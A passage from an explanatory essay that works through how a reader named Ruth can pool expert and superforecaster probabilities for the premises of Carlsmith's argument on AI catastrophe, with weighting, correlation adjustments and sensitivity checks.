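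Using separate midpoints for premises 4 and 5 ignores a connection between the estimates, since Carlsmith gave both premises higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. His 65% and 40% multiply to 26%, while their 25% and 5% multiply to 1.25%. Those products average 13.6%, but the midpoints multiply to only 10.1%. Ruth can instead treat the two premises as one step, to which she would give 10% herself. If she gives the experts' 13.6% a weight of 0.65, halfway between the weights she used before, her estimate for the step becomes 12.4% and her estimate for the whole chain becomes 4.2%.

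If Ruth's weight of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the experts are right about machine learning, she should raise that chance to 99% once she supposes premise 3 is true, before she estimates premise 4. This makes little difference to Ruth because her 50% for premise 4 was close to the experts' 45%. A reader who had given premise 4 only 10% would have to raise their weighted average from 38% to about 45%.

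Finally, Ruth adds the cases in which alignment isn't much harder but carelessness leads to catastrophe anyway. Suppose this happens in one in a hundred of the cases where the first two premises are true and the third is false. With her original impressions, that adds 0.55 percentage points and brings her total to about 0.7%. After weighting, it adds 0.39 points and brings the total to 4.6%. Her total rises by a factor of seven, much less than her chain estimate does, because the added cases were originally five times as likely as the chain.

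As a check, she pools the conclusions directly. She averages Carlsmith's original 5% and the superforecasters' 1% to get 3%, then gives that a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.11% a weight of 0.2, which produces 2.4%. The direct figure is lower mainly because the experts she chose for premises 1 and 3 gave higher numbers than Carlsmith did. It also doesn't use what she knows about emergencies.

Her total depends most on how she handled premise 3. If she gave the experts on that premise a weight of 0.2, her estimate for it would be 13.6% and her total would be 1.8%. If she kept the weight at 0.8 but trusted people who, like Garfinkel, say 15%, her total would be 1.7%. If she fully trusted the experts who say 60%, it would be 5.6%.
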